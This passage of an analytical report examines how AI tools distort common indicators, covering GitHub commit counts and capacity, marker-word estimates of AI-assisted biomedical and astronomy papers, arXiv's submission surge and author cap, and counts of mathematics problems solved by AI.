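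### The August outage and the new hardware

GitHub's outage on 17 August 2026 is evidence that demand on the site really grew, because a change in how activity is counted can't overload a network. The outage lasted 7 hours and 47 minutes and affected the website, logins, pull requests, automated tests and Copilot. Three days later, in *The August 17 outage, and the work ahead* (2026), GitHub's chief technology officer, Vlad Fedorov, called this outage and an earlier one "capacity failures at their core" (quoted in Tsai, *GitHub Outage*, 2026), meaning that demand had outgrown critical parts of the system before the company enlarged them.

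The technical details make the outage slightly weaker evidence than that account suggests. Hochstein (2026), in *Tough days at GitHub, a continuing series*, quotes the incident report in which GitHub attributes the outage to a new peak in traffic at one of its US sites. The peak overwhelmed load balancers, the machines that distribute incoming requests among servers. But the problem started when one component reached its limit and failed to expand, because the rule for adding capacity was based on a different limit. With a correct rule, the same traffic might have caused no outage. Fedorov said that no configuration change had caused the failures, but the rule could already have been wrong for some time.

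GitHub's spending on hardware is more persuasive. By August, it had added more than 3 million processor cores and 120 petabytes of fast storage, and its existing data centers had no power left for more equipment. By late October, it had added 4 million cores and 160 petabytes for the year, according to Tom's Hardware's *GitHub says massive influx of AI-generated code*. Raman and Celenza (2026), in *Inside GitHub's new Git storage architecture*, describe how GitHub also rebuilt its storage system so that thousands of agents can push to a single repository at once.

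These figures come from GitHub too, so they aren't fully independent of Octoverse. But a company gains little from buying machines it doesn't need, and users around the world noticed the outage. Daigle also reports that use of GitHub Actions, the service that tests code after each change, rose from 1 billion minutes a week in 2025 to 2.1 billion in one week of April 2026. So the growth in traffic is very likely real. This doesn't confirm the number of commits, because agents also add traffic when they read code, run tests and check for updates.

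### Commits as a measure of human effort

Commits on GitHub have grown much faster than the number of people using it. The site had about 180 million accounts in 2025, up 23% in a year. Even if accounts grew by another 23% the next year, commits per account would have risen from at most 8 in September 2025 to about 33 in September 2026. People did not start doing four times as much work, so most of the additional commits must come from agents and other automation, whether or not they are signed.

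Dividing the number of commits by a typical number per person no longer gives a usable estimate of labor, because commit size depends on the tool. Amplifying notes that Replit's agent saves a commit after each instruction from the user, while another agent may work for an hour and save one. *Agentic Much?* found that commits made with an agent's help were larger than those made by people alone. According to Rojas, about 87% of agent-drafted pull requests change more than one file, compared with 79% of other pull requests. A rise in commits could therefore mean more work or the same work split into smaller pieces, and commits could fall even while the amount of work increases.

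Commits and pull requests that no agent signed give only an upper limit on purely human work, and how useful that limit is depends on the sample. In Nesbitt's projects it is about 95% of commits, which rules out very little. For GitHub as a whole, it means people began fewer than 60% of September's pull requests without an agent's draft. Trends in unsigned work are also hard to interpret. In aiworld.eu's data, pull requests without an agent as co-author rose from about 300,000 to 400,000 and then fell for two months from March 2026. The aiworld.eu story suggests that generative AI helped with many of them. If so, the decline could mean that people did less, or that some of them switched to tools that sign their work.

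RedMonk found no measurable effect on human contributions in its fifteen projects, but the sample had so few signed commits that a large effect would have been surprising.

Comments and approvals follow human attention more closely than commits do. The 2025 edition of Octoverse reports that the number of new pull requests grew by 20%, while comments on pull requests and issues grew by only 0.35%. However, AI tools now review code too, so comment counts, like commit counts, can include their activity. The number of different people who approve changes each month may be a more reliable measure, at least in projects that require a person's approval.

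Older commit counts are still reasonable evidence of human activity if the analyst removes conventional bots. Indicators that span the arrival of coding agents are harder to interpret. The World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a United Nations agency, ranks countries in its Global Innovation Index partly by GitHub commits per million people aged 15 to 69, a range meant to approximate the pool of possible developers. WIPO's *Software Collaboration Hits 5 Billion GitHub Commits* explains that the indicator covers public projects and excludes automated activity that produces "non-productive commits". This rule suited bots that updated a date every night. An agent's commits are automated but often useful, so WIPO must either exclude real software or credit a country's population with work that agents did. If it counts these commits, a country could rise in the ranking because its programmers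 switched to a tool that commits more often.

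## Estimating AI-assisted writing from the words in scientific papers

AI tools often add their names to the code they write, but scientists seldom mention that AI helped them write a paper. In *More than half of recent astronomy papers are written with language-model assistance*, Saad and Ting (2026) found such a statement in only 0.81% of astronomy papers from 2025. Biologists may disclose AI use more often. Abrishami reports in *LLM use is acknowledged almost as often as specialized AI tools* that 17% of biology preprints acknowledge using a large language model, though not necessarily for writing.

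Researchers therefore look for traces of AI in the prose itself. Chatbots use certain words, such as "delve", "underscore" and "pivotal", far more often than scientists did before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Researchers use the spread of these marker words to estimate how many papers AI helped to write.

### Why single papers are harder to judge than large collections

A marker word in one paper is very weak evidence of AI use, because people also use such words without AI. Even "these" is a marker, and about a third of biomedical abstracts would contain it without any AI. In a collection of 10,000 abstracts, that would be about 3,300, and chance would typically change the count by only about 50. If 5,000 contain it, the way people write has changed, although nobody can tell which abstracts account for the increase.

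Software that judges texts one at a time has a poor record. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (Liang, 2026) describes a test of seven popular detectors on essays that non-native speakers wrote for an English exam. The detectors labeled more than half of these essays as AI-generated, yet made almost no mistakes on essays by American eighth graders. Asking ChatGPT to rewrite its own scientific abstracts in more technical language cut the highest detection rate from 68% to 28%. Adding up verdicts on many texts doesn't solve the problem. When tested on scientific text, two of three detectors gave almost the same estimate of the share of AI sentences whatever the true share was.

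Detectors have improved since those tests. In *Fine-Grained Detection of AI-Generated Writing in the Biomedical Literature*, Richard She ran the newer detector Pangram on 1,000 papers from 2021, and it flagged none. When he had three recent models rewrite sections of human papers, it flagged every rewritten section. An editor can now spot long passages of raw AI text fairly reliably, at least from models the detector was trained to recognize. Light editing is much harder to detect in a single paper. *Accelerated Drift of Scientific Prose in the LLM Era* (2026) cautions that features associated with AI writing can also come from translation help, the style of a discipline or non-native English, and it gives results only for whole collections and topics.

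### From one word to a lower bound

*Most Biomedical Publications Show Signs of LLM-Assisted Writing* (Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak, 2026) covers 1,194,287 papers published from 2017 through 2025. All came from PubMed Central, a free archive run by the US National Institutes of Health, and had Introduction, Methods, Results and Discussion sections. The 379 marker words came from an earlier paper by the same group, *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* (Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues, 2025). The list includes only words that fit any research topic, so a new disease or technique shouldn't affect the count.

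For each word, Holzwarth and colleagues calculated the fraction of papers that contain it at least once. They fitted a straight line to the years 2018–2022 and extended it to 2025. The line gives p, the fraction of papers that would contain the word if nobody used AI. The fraction that actually contain it is q. If AI helped with a fraction β of all papers, and a fraction p_AI of those contain the word, then:

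q = (1 − β) × p + β × p_AI

This is the equation for an imperfect detector again, with the word as the detector. Solving it for β gives:

β = (q − p) ÷ (p_AI − p)

Nobody can observe p_AI directly, because assisted papers carry no label. But it can't be more than 1, and using 1 makes the denominator as large as possible. The result is a lower bound:

β ≥ (q − p) ÷ (1 − p)

In December 2025, 50% of abstracts contained "these", an excess of 17 percentage points over the 33% the trend line predicted. Even if AI put the word into every abstract it helped write, 33% of those would have contained it anyway, so only the other 67% could add to the excess. So AI must have helped write at least 0.17 ÷ 0.67, or 25%, of abstracts.

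The true share could be much higher. If only 70% of assisted abstracts contained "these", the share would be 0.17 ÷ (0.70 − 0.33), or 46%.

### Combining words

To get closer to the true share, the researchers count papers that contain at least one word from a set. An assisted paper is more likely to contain a word from a larger set, so setting p_AI to 1 becomes more realistic as the set grows. The choice of words still matters. The 200 rarest markers together gave an estimate of only 11% for abstracts, less than "these" alone, presumably because many assisted abstracts contain none of them.

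Too many common words cause a different problem, which is easier to see if the formula counts papers with none of the words:

1 − β ≤ (1 − q) ÷ (1 − p)

For comparisons between countries, the researchers used a fixed set of 251 marker words. In 2025, 5% of full papers contained none of them, while the published estimate implies that the trend line predicted about 16%. Dividing 5 by 16 shows that at most 31% of papers were written without AI help, so AI helped with at least 69% (the paper reports 68%, using unrounded figures). When nearly every paper would contain a marker word anyway, a small error in the trend line changes this bound a lot. For example, if the prediction should have been 10%, the bound would drop to 50%.

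Holzwarth and colleagues therefore tried 19 cutoffs for how common a marker word could be. They discarded any that gave a standard error above 2.5 percentage points and kept the one with the highest bound. At that cutoff almost every paper contained a marker word, so they treated the bound as an estimate of the actual share.

The group's earlier study used the simple gap q − p and found that AI had helped with at least 13.5% of abstracts in 2024. The new method gives 31% for the same year. Kobak told Wang Fang (2026), in *90%的生物医学论文有AI辅助迹象*, a Chinese news report on the study, that he had at first suspected a miscalculation.

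### Nine in ten biomedical papers

By this method, the share of full papers with signs of AI help rose from 19% in 2023 to 52% in 2024 and 77% in 2025. In December 2025 it was 89%. The researchers also estimated each section separately, first using all of its text and then using a random passage of 255 words:

| Part of the paper | Median length in words | AI-assisted, all text | AI-assisted, 255-word passage |
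|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract | 248 | 68% | 67% |
| Introduction | 595 | 63% | 59% |
| Methods | 1,270 | 54% | 32% |
| Results | 1,852 | 58% | 46% |
| Discussion | 1,179 | 78% | 68% |
| Full paper | 5,156 | 89% | 40% |

All the percentages are for December 2025. Comparing passages is fairer than comparing whole sections, because a longer section gives authors more opportunities to use AI and leaves more room for a marker word to appear. In the passages, AI help appears to be about twice as common in the Discussion, where authors interpret their findings, as in the Methods. The figure for a random passage from anywhere in the paper is 40%, less than half the headline figure, and is a better guide to how much of the text AI helped with.

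The researchers checked their procedure on simulated data, with 100,000 artificial papers per year, 500 marker words and a known share of AI help. The estimate was within 2 percentage points of the truth for every share they tried. This shows that the arithmetic works. It didn't test the trend line, because the simulation took human word frequencies from artificial papers without AI. The artificial papers also had no length, which matters for the astronomy results below.

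Other evidence also suggests that the words have a common source. infoDOCKET's *How Much Are LLMs Changing the Language of Academic Papers After ChatGPT?* (2025) summarizes a study in which the correlation between "underscore" and "pivotal" in the same papers rose from 0.03 in 2022 to 0.45 in 2024. If each word had become popular separately, they would have been less likely to appear together.

Surveys provide a rough outside check on these estimates. Holzwarth and colleagues cite a mid-2025 survey by the publisher Wiley in which over 70% of respondents used AI for help with writing, close to the estimate of 77% for that year's papers. In mid-2023, 22% of surveyed authors listed in PubMed, a database of biomedical research, said they had used AI to write or edit manuscripts, compared with an estimate of 19%.

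The match is worse for 2024, when the estimate is 52% but 28% of 5,229 researchers in one survey said they had used AI to edit a paper. Some of this gap is expected, because most papers have several authors and only one needs to use AI. Researchers may also be reluctant to admit using it. In March 2026, 44.6% of 10,480 researchers in another survey said they used AI every time or almost every time they polished or edited a paper, according to *AIはバイオ研究者の生き方をどう変えるか*, a Japanese series on AI in biology. The surveys leave little doubt that AI help is widespread, but we can't tell from them whether the share of papers written with it is 60% or 90%.

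### The mixture method, which needs a sample of AI text

Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying large language model usage in scientific papers*, avoided setting p_AI to 1. They had a language model produce scientific text and measured its word frequencies. They did the same for human papers from 2020, then looked for the mix of the two that best matched the newer papers:

observed word frequencies = (1 − α) × human frequencies + α × AI frequencies

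Here α is the share of sentences that AI substantially changed, so it isn't comparable to the share of papers with any AI help. In tests on human text from 2022 mixed with known proportions of AI text, up to 25%, the method's error stayed below 3.5 percentage points.

They then applied it to 1,121,912 papers and preprints. By September 2024, α had reached 22.5% for computer science abstracts, 8.9% for abstracts in Nature journals and 7.7% for mathematics. The computer science figure for November 2022, when almost nobody could have used ChatGPT, was 2.4%, so false alarms explain little of the rise. The share was somewhat higher for first authors who posted three or more preprints a year (22.9%) than for those who posted fewer (20.0%), though this doesn't show that AI caused the growth in the number of preprints.

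The weakness is that researchers have to guess how scientists use AI, and a different model or instruction may produce different word frequencies. Holzwarth and colleagues point to two mixture studies of computer science abstracts from early 2024. An earlier paper by Liang's group found 18%, while Mingmeng Geng and Roberto Trotta found 35%. The months differ slightly, but adoption can't have changed enough between January and February to explain the gap. Liang's dissertation reports that the method stayed accurate on peer reviews when the researchers changed the instruction given to the model. The difference between 18% and 35% suggests that research groups' methods vary more than such tests account for.

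Marker-word estimates need no AI sample, which is their main advantage. In exchange, they reveal less about how much AI contributed to each paper.

### Differences between countries

AI help is most common in countries where English isn't most people's first language. Holzwarth and colleagues estimate that in 2025 researchers used it in 85% of papers from South Korea, 82% from China and 80% from Taiwan, compared with 39% from the United States and 28% from the United Kingdom. The share was 37% across all countries where most people are native English speakers and 72% across the rest. Many researchers use AI for translation and language editing, which is the most obvious explanation.

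The size of the gap is less certain than its direction. Even in 2022, 92% of papers from the English-speaking countries contained at least one of the 251 marker words, compared with 79% elsewhere. That leaves few papers without a marker, so the estimate depends heavily on the assumption that every assisted paper contains one. If only 98% of assisted papers did, the 37% estimate would rise to about 54% and the 72% estimate to about 81%. The researchers warn that some of the country figures may be too low.

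Liu, He and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Assisted Writing is Growing Fastest among Less Established Scientists*, found a much smaller gap when they applied the mixture method to the Introduction and Discussion sections of about two million papers from PubMed Central. Between 2021 and 2024, the share of AI-generated sentences rose from 3.8% to 19.3% in non-English-speaking countries and from 5.7% to 17.1% in English-speaking ones.

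One possible reason is that the mixture method largely misses light proofreading, which may be especially common among non-native speakers. This can't be the whole explanation, because Pangram, which looks for AI-written passages, also shows a wide gap. Richard She found such passages in 32% of 2025 papers from South Korea, 26% from China and 7.4% from the United States. Liu and colleagues' analysis also ends a year earlier and counts a country as English-speaking if at least 20% of its people speak English, which puts more countries in that group.

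### What happens when papers get longer

The strongest challenge to the 89% estimate comes from astronomy. Saad and Ting applied the word-presence method to the full text of astronomy papers, using 38 marker words, and got 47% for 2025. They then repeated the calculation with ten ordinary words, including "galaxy", "observed" and "temperature", which there is no particular reason to expect AI to add. The estimate should have been zero, but it was 51%. A second set of common words, such as "consistent" and "substantial", gave a similar result.

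Saad and Ting blame the length of the papers. The median main text grew from about 4,500 words in 2015 to 6,400 in 2025, and a longer paper is more likely to contain any given word. The trend line can account for steady growth, but not for growth that speeds up or otherwise departs from a straight line. Suppose 16% of human papers contain no marker word, and papers then become 10% longer than the trend predicted. If the words fall at random, only about 13% will have none, and the method will estimate that about 17% of papers had AI help even if none did.

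This objection applies to the biomedical full-text figure, because Holzwarth and colleagues also record only whether a word appears somewhere in the paper. It matters little for their abstracts, which are short, and not at all for the passages, which are all 255 words long. Holzwarth and colleagues report no test with control words and no paper lengths by year, so readers can't tell from the study how large the error is. They don't appear to have replied publicly.

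In astronomy, the 51% result for control words means that papers containing none of those words were only 49% as common as the trend predicted. If length distorted the biomedical data just as much, correcting for it would lower the 2025 estimate from 77% to about 53%, and the December estimate from 89% to about 78%. The same correction would eliminate astronomy's 47% estimate. These numbers are only illustrative, because the distortion varies with the choice of words.

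The fixed-length passages are better evidence. In December 2025, 68% of passages from the Discussion showed signs of AI help, and a paper counts as assisted if its Discussion was. So even if the objection is right, the share of assisted papers is at least about two-thirds, and 89% is better read as the top of a plausible range.

Saad and Ting's own method also gives high estimates. They count how often marker words appear relative to a paper's length. They take the rate for human writing from papers from before 2020, and the rate for assisted writing from 392 papers whose authors declared AI use. A statistical model then estimates the share of assisted papers that best explains the counts. The estimates are 20% for 2024, 54% for 2025 and 87% for the first half of 2026.

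The result depends a lot on the declared papers. When Saad and Ting removed them and ran the model on the control words, it classified 57% of papers as assisted, based on words like "galaxy". People who declare AI use may also not be typical of those who use it. The estimate for 2025 rises by 22 percentage points if they use marker words twice as heavily as undeclared users, and falls by 4 if they use them half as heavily. Almost all the declarations mention only grammar, clarity or language editing. But in the blog post *What Fraction of Astronomy Papers use LLMs?*, telescoper (2026), a journal editor, says that authors who declare AI use understate how much they used it.

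### Changing vocabulary

All of these methods rely on an assumption about how people would write today without AI, because nobody has been able to observe this directly since 2022. Extending the old trend is reasonable for a year or two but becomes less reliable over time. Saad and Ting got their 54% estimate by assuming that the pre-2020 trend continued. If human use of the words had instead stopped changing in 2020, their estimate would be about 80%.

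People may copy AI vocabulary in their own writing. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026), a study of papers from a human-computer interaction conference, cites research that found the same words spreading in spontaneous academic speech on podcasts. If scientists now write "underscore" because they keep reading it, the method will count them as AI users and the estimate will be too high.

Other people avoid words associated with AI, which makes the estimate too low. Geng and Trotta found that "delve" became less common after it became known as a sign of AI in early 2024, while less conspicuous words such as "significant" kept rising. Holzwarth and colleagues don't know whether copying AI's words or avoiding them has the stronger effect. They expect both effects to be slower and smaller than the direct effect of AI editing, which is plausible for 2025 but will be harder to defend each year.

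Saad and Ting estimate that AI-assisted papers used marker words at 3.5 times the human rate in early 2023 but only 1.5 times by 2026. A method that assumes a constant ratio could wrongly show this as a decline in AI use. As markers become rarer in assisted papers, fewer of those papers contain any, so the estimate from Holzwarth and colleagues' method drops further below the true share.

Authors who delete telltale words are one cause, and newer models that write differently are probably another. In Richard She's test, for example, the detector Pangram recognized all the abstracts from GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, but classified only 7 out of 10 as fully AI-generated when they came from the newly released ChatGPT 5.1, which it hadn't yet fully learned to detect.

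Researchers can update their word lists, but words chosen because they rose are guaranteed to show a rise. To avoid this, Saad and Ting chose 34 words from astronomy papers of 2023 and 2024 and tested them on later papers. They accepted only words that had risen in all eight subfields, so that a discovery in one subfield wouldn't count as a change in style. In 2025 and 2026, 32 of the 34 were still more than 20% above their expected rate. The new list gave an estimate of 80% for 2025, compared with 67% for the old list in the same simplified version of the model, which suggests that the old list was missing some AI use.

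### What counts as AI help

An author who asks a chatbot to correct the grammar in one section counts the same as one who has it write the whole paper. Andrew Gray of University College London told Wang Fang that current detection methods can't tell these two uses apart, which makes it hard for journals to screen out poor AI-generated work.

Estimates of heavier use are much lower. Pangram flagged at least one passage as AI-written in 12.4% of the 5,077 papers from 2025 that Richard She examined, and classified only six papers as entirely AI-generated. His sample came from 13 well-known journals, several of them highly selective, and excluded Methods sections, so his figure isn't directly comparable to the 2025 estimate of 77% for PubMed Central. But the gap is large enough to suggest that most AI help in 2025 was editing, or drafting that people then rewrote.

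Word counts are also almost useless for determining who did the research. If a biologist spends five years on an experiment and has a chatbot polish the Discussion, the paper adds to the 89%. The method would miss AI's role in a paper where AI proposed the hypothesis, wrote the analysis code and found the result, but a person wrote the text without help.

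## Paper counts when AI can write papers

Analysts have long counted papers to estimate the amount of research in a field and which countries lead it. Stanford University's annual AI Index compares countries by number of AI papers. Its 2025 edition ranked China first by total papers and the United States first among the most-cited papers, so a country's rank already depended on which papers were counted.

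Using papers to measure effort relies on a simple relationship:

papers = hours of research ÷ hours per paper

If a paper takes about as much work this year as last year, twice as many papers means roughly twice as much research. If AI cuts the hours per paper by 30%, the same people working the same hours produce 43% more papers, and an analyst counting papers would mistake the increase for growth in effort.

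The assumption was always approximate. Universities reward long publication lists, and some journals will print nearly anything for a fee. FQxI's *Beating Back Fraud in Mathematics* quotes an estimate by the mathematician Ilka Agricola that fake, nonsensical and AI-generated papers in such journals now outnumber serious research papers in mathematics. Counts of published papers also miss good work. The mathematician David Bessis, in *The fall of the theorem economy*, says his brightest idea was never published, though other papers have cited the preprint dozens of times.

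Research and writing used to take long enough to keep most people's output within a narrow range. Writing for arXiv, the world's largest preprint server, Boboris (2026) explains in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* why there is no longer "an easily discernible, practical limit" to how fast anyone can produce independent papers.

### How arXiv's submissions doubled

arXiv received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. That is growth of about 10% a year for eight years, followed by 40% a year for two. At the old rate, September 2026 would have brought about 24,700 submissions, so the actual total was 63% above trend. If human effort had stayed on its old path, the work behind an average submission would have fallen by about 39%.

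That calculation attributes all of the faster growth to AI, which probably overstates AI's effect, since the number of researchers may also have grown faster than before. But Boboris names AI tools as one of the causes, and it is hard to think of another cause that would quadruple the growth rate.

Growth was fastest in AI. Avasthi (2026), a critic of arXiv's new rules, reports that submissions to its artificial intelligence category grew more than sixfold in the same two years. Gault (2026), writing for the news site 404 Media, gives the sixfold figure for computer science as a whole, which is much less likely. If other fields had held steady, computer science would have had to start with under a fifth of all submissions for the total only to double, and it was already arXiv's largest field. Either way, the rise in submissions does not mean that there were six times as many AI researchers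 as in 2024.

These totals count only the papers that arXiv announced, not those it rejected. Data & Society, a research institute, reports that rejection rates were low and stable until 2023 and have climbed sharply since. Submissions have therefore probably grown even faster than the totals.

### What a limit on authors does to the count

On 1 October 2026, arXiv limited each submitter to two new papers per calendar month and three active submissions at a time. Rejected papers count toward the limit. arXiv had previously left such limits to its volunteer moderators. Boboris calls the new rule a stopgap while arXiv works out a reasonable submission rate for authors who use AI.

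Submissions rose despite the limit. Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reports a record 42,152 in October, 4.4% more than in September. Both months had 22 weekdays, so the increase wasn't due to extra working days. But October is often busier than September, so the total might have risen further without the limit.

The limit can lower the paper count even when everybody is doing as much research as before. Suppose that in one month 30,000 people submit one paper each and 2,000 people submit five each, for a total of 40,000. A limit of two per person lowers the total to 34,000. Some of the missing papers will turn up in later months. Others will never appear, because their authors combine two thin papers into one or post them elsewhere.

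The limit also applies only to the person who submits. The journal editor and blogger telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to get around it by having co-authors take turns submitting. A team that used to submit everything through one account would then appear as several submitters, so the number of active submitters could rise without anyone new joining the field.

arXiv now limits each submitter to two papers a month, which caps papers per submitter, a measure that might have been the best evidence of AI's effect on individual output. The limit also implies that October's papers came from at least about 21,000 different submitters, if arXiv applied it without exceptions and few of those papers were left over from September.

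The limit will remove more papers as AI improves, because more people will be able to write three or more a month. An analyst therefore can't repair the series by allowing for a one-time drop in October 2026, which assumes that the limit always removes the same number of papers.

The monthly total rose in October, which doesn't fit Avasthi's argument that the total now depends on how much time moderators have rather than on how much science people do. That argument could become true later.

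The October limit was also the latest of several changes. Gault lists three earlier ones from the preceding year:

| Date | Change at arXiv | Likely effect on counts |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | Stops taking computer science review and position papers, unless peer reviewers have already approved them | Removes two kinds of paper |
| January 2026 | Requires new authors to get an endorsement from an established one; an academic email address no longer suffices | Delays or deters newcomers |
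| May 2026 | Announces one-year bans for people who submit AI slop | Removes some heavy submitters |
| October 2026 | Limits each submitter to two papers a month | Caps the most prolific |

The Decoder, a news site about AI, notes that the first change was technically not a new rule, because arXiv had never officially accepted review and position papers, although moderators used to let them through. Paper counts can therefore stop being comparable over time even when the written policy stays the same. arXiv also decided to require an English version of every paper. When Physics Today covered that decision, arXiv was receiving roughly 24,000 submissions a month on average, which suggests that much of the doubling came late in the two-year period.

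All of these rules lower the count, so they can't have caused the surge, but they make it harder to say how large it would have been without them.

### More papers per person, or more people?

Growth could come from the same researchers writing more or from new people submitting papers, and accounts from people close to arXiv differ. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs its editorial advisory council, told Gault that a fairly small proportion of authors submit many low-quality papers and take up much of the moderators' time. Boboris says submissions per author are rising sharply across open repositories. But the person Data & Society interviewed about arXiv said the surge came mainly from new submitters who had learned within minutes how to produce something that looks like a paper.

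Both accounts can be true, because the people who create the most work for moderators need not supply most of the growth. October's total is evidence that newcomers supplied most of it. If a few prolific authors had supplied it, a limit of two papers each should have lowered the total noticeably, unless their co-authors very quickly began submitting in their place or many of October's papers had been waiting for moderators since September.

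The best-known study of individual output, by Keigo Kusumegi and colleagues (*Science*, December 2025), covers an earlier period. They analyzed about two million preprints posted from 2018 to mid-2024 on arXiv, bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (social science). They ran an AI-text detector on the abstracts and treated an author's first flagged abstract as the start of AI use. After that point, AI users posted about a third more papers on arXiv, and over half more on bioRxiv and SSRN, than authors with no flagged abstracts.

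This comparison has a similar weakness to the GitHub study of AI and developers' output. Researchers may turn to AI because they have a lot to write up. They also have to post a paper before the detector can flag it, so the estimated start of AI use will tend to fall in a productive period. Part of the gain may therefore reflect this timing rather than an effect of AI.

Even if the estimate is taken at face value, a gain of a third is too small to explain the later rise in submissions. If every author gained that much, the expected 24,700 submissions for September 2026 would rise to about 33,000, still more than 7,000 short of the actual number. The rest must have come from additional submitters or from AI tools that save much more work than those of 2024.

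Kusumegi and colleagues also found that, among papers without signs of AI, those in more complex prose were more likely to be accepted by a journal or conference. Among AI-assisted papers, those in more complex prose were less likely to be accepted. Good prose used to be a rough sign of careful work, and moderators relied on it. The study doesn't show that AI-assisted papers are worse on average.

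Gault quotes arXiv as saying there are more "thin papers of narrow scope", more cases of several papers cut from a single study, and more dense papers written by AI. arXiv has not published figures for any of these.

### A conference and a data dump

STOC, a leading annual conference in theoretical computer science, shows the same change at a smaller scale. In November 2026, the public list for the 2027 edition had 1,665 submissions, compared with about 800 for each of the two previous editions, even though the organizers had limited each author to five submissions. The program committee says that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. It now publishes every submission under its authors' names and requires a video of one author explaining the work.

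The video requirement is meant to make each paper take human effort again, since an author has to understand a proof well enough to present it. If it works, future counts will again be some measure of human effort, but analysts won't be able to compare them with counts from before the rule. Counts of accepted papers are no substitute, because they depend largely on how many talks the organizers can fit in.

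In a more extreme case, on 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers written by an unreleased model. At two papers a month, a single arXiv submitter would need 30 years to post them. OpenAI put them on GitHub instead, so they would not appear in arXiv's record total for that month.

The size of the release depends heavily on the unit, as figures from Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, show:

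| What one counts | Number |
|---|---|
| Papers | 722 |
| Open problems with some result | 372 |
| Problems solved in full | about 234 |
| Problems on a list of the 500 most important | 90 |
| Results of the highest theoretical interest | at least 3 |

OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems. Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) reports OpenAI's statement that nearly all the results came from one AI agent and one prompt. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate the average computing cost at $100 to $1,000 per result. If failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, the full cost was about $1,000 to $11,000 per result, still far less than the salary of a mathematician who spends a year on one problem.

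These papers contain important mathematics, unlike much of what arXiv's moderators complain about. In one, the model proved that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8. The positions of the function's zeros determine how evenly the prime numbers are spaced, and nobody had previously ruled out zeros in a strip of any fixed width. Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) collected mathematicians' responses. Tim Santens said he had thought of this result as "complete science fiction". Roman Sauer was stunned to find a favorite technique of his own in the solutions to two very different problems.

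About 42% of the results come with a complete proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI withdrew three proofs and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research at this level.

A paper count gives the zeta function proof the same weight as one of four papers that an author has made from a single study. The count can rise because AI has solved a famous problem or because it has made filler easy to produce, and readers can't tell which from the count alone. The same is true of counts of papers on AI safety, or on any other topic, when they are used to measure how much work people are doing.

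### Counting solved problems instead

One way around this is to count important problems solved instead of papers. Damon Binder (2026) does this for mathematics in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*. He needs some measure of importance because AI companies have also announced solutions to problems that hardly anyone cared about. His example is a set of ten obscure problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, which OpenAI announced as solved in October 2025.

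Binder ranks open problems by how often papers mention them, then tracks when the top 100 are resolved. In the six months to early December 2026, 32 were resolved, more than in the 34 years from 1992 to 2025 combined, when the highest count in a single year was four. The 32 include the Riemann hypothesis, which Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved with internal Claude models on 20 November.

Binder also tested the idea that AI mostly finds counterexamples, which a computer might do by searching through many cases. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. In OpenAI's release, the figure was 78 of 372, or 21%. Both sources suggest that, relative to finding counterexamples, AI is at least as good as people at proving general statements.

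This measure uses the same kind of record as a paper count, but papers that take little effort to write barely affect it. A thousand thin papers on the Riemann hypothesis would add a thousand mentions to a problem that already ranks near the top, and none of them would solve it. To fake a resolution, someone would need a false proof that passes expert review and, increasingly, a computer check. A solved problem is also direct evidence of capability. If an AI system solves a problem that people failed to solve for decades, it can do something that was previously out of reach, regardless of how many others use it or what arXiv's rules are at the time.

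### Where the problem count can mislead

The ranking measures how much papers discuss a problem, which isn't quite the same as how important it is. Papers often mention the Riemann hypothesis because they prove results that assume it is true. A problem without a standard name is hard to search for and will rank too low. Mentions also jump when somebody solves a problem, so the ranking should use only papers from before the solution. Otherwise, problems that AI recently solved will rank too high.

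ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026), the source of the 500 problems in the table above, ranks problems by importance without counting mentions. Language models compare problems two at a time and pick the more important one, and a statistical model turns their choices on 1,273 problems into a ranking. OpenAI's release alone had results on 90 of the 500, or 18%. By both lists, then, AI is solving problems that matter. But the lists aren't fully independent, because language models learned what mathematicians find important from the same papers that Binder counts. ProofAtlas also cautions that its ranking isn't an expert consensus.

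It is also hard to decide what counts as resolved. ProofAtlas lists 243 of its 500 problems as open with some cases solved, and a tally of full solutions leaves out this partial progress. The October result on the zeta function, for example, would have added nothing to the entry for the Riemann hypothesis, although it settled a major question by ruling out Siegel zeros, a hypothetical kind of exception that mathematicians had long tried to exclude. A single proof can also settle several entries, so the 32 solutions may rest on fewer than 32 separate breakthroughs.

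The count also combines problems that AI solved alone with those that people solved with heavy use of AI, and it omits the number of attempts. OpenAI's model got some result on about 9% of the problems it received. Leech and colleagues call that rate "insanely impressive", but the model still failed on some 3,600 problems. Someone who looks only at solved problems could easily overestimate the chance that AI will solve the next one.

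Monthly paper counts are also an uncertain guide to when a capability emerged, because AI companies decide when to publish. Hundreds of results can appear in a day even if a model found them over several weeks. The counts show when the public learned of a capability, which may be well after the company did.

Mathematicians care about understanding a problem as well as solving it. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, knows of no direct practical use for OpenAI's results, but has no doubt that mathematicians who understood the new ideas could do many new things with them. The number of solved problems doesn't show how much mathematicians have understood or used those ideas.

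The most serious limitation is that the problems will run out. After 32 solutions, 68 of the top 100 remain, enough for about 13 months at the recent pace. The pace will probably slow before then, because the remaining problems tend to be harder. A drop in new solutions in 2027 would therefore be poor evidence that AI progress had stalled.

New problems may not replace the old ones either. Willison (2026) quotes the mathematician Terence Tao's warning that AI users are mining good open problems "in a non-renewable fashion". According to Tao, even a rumor that someone is working on a problem can set off a massive AI effort to solve it first, which gives researchers a reason to keep promising questions to themselves. If they do, the published record will lack the problems that would have made the best tests.

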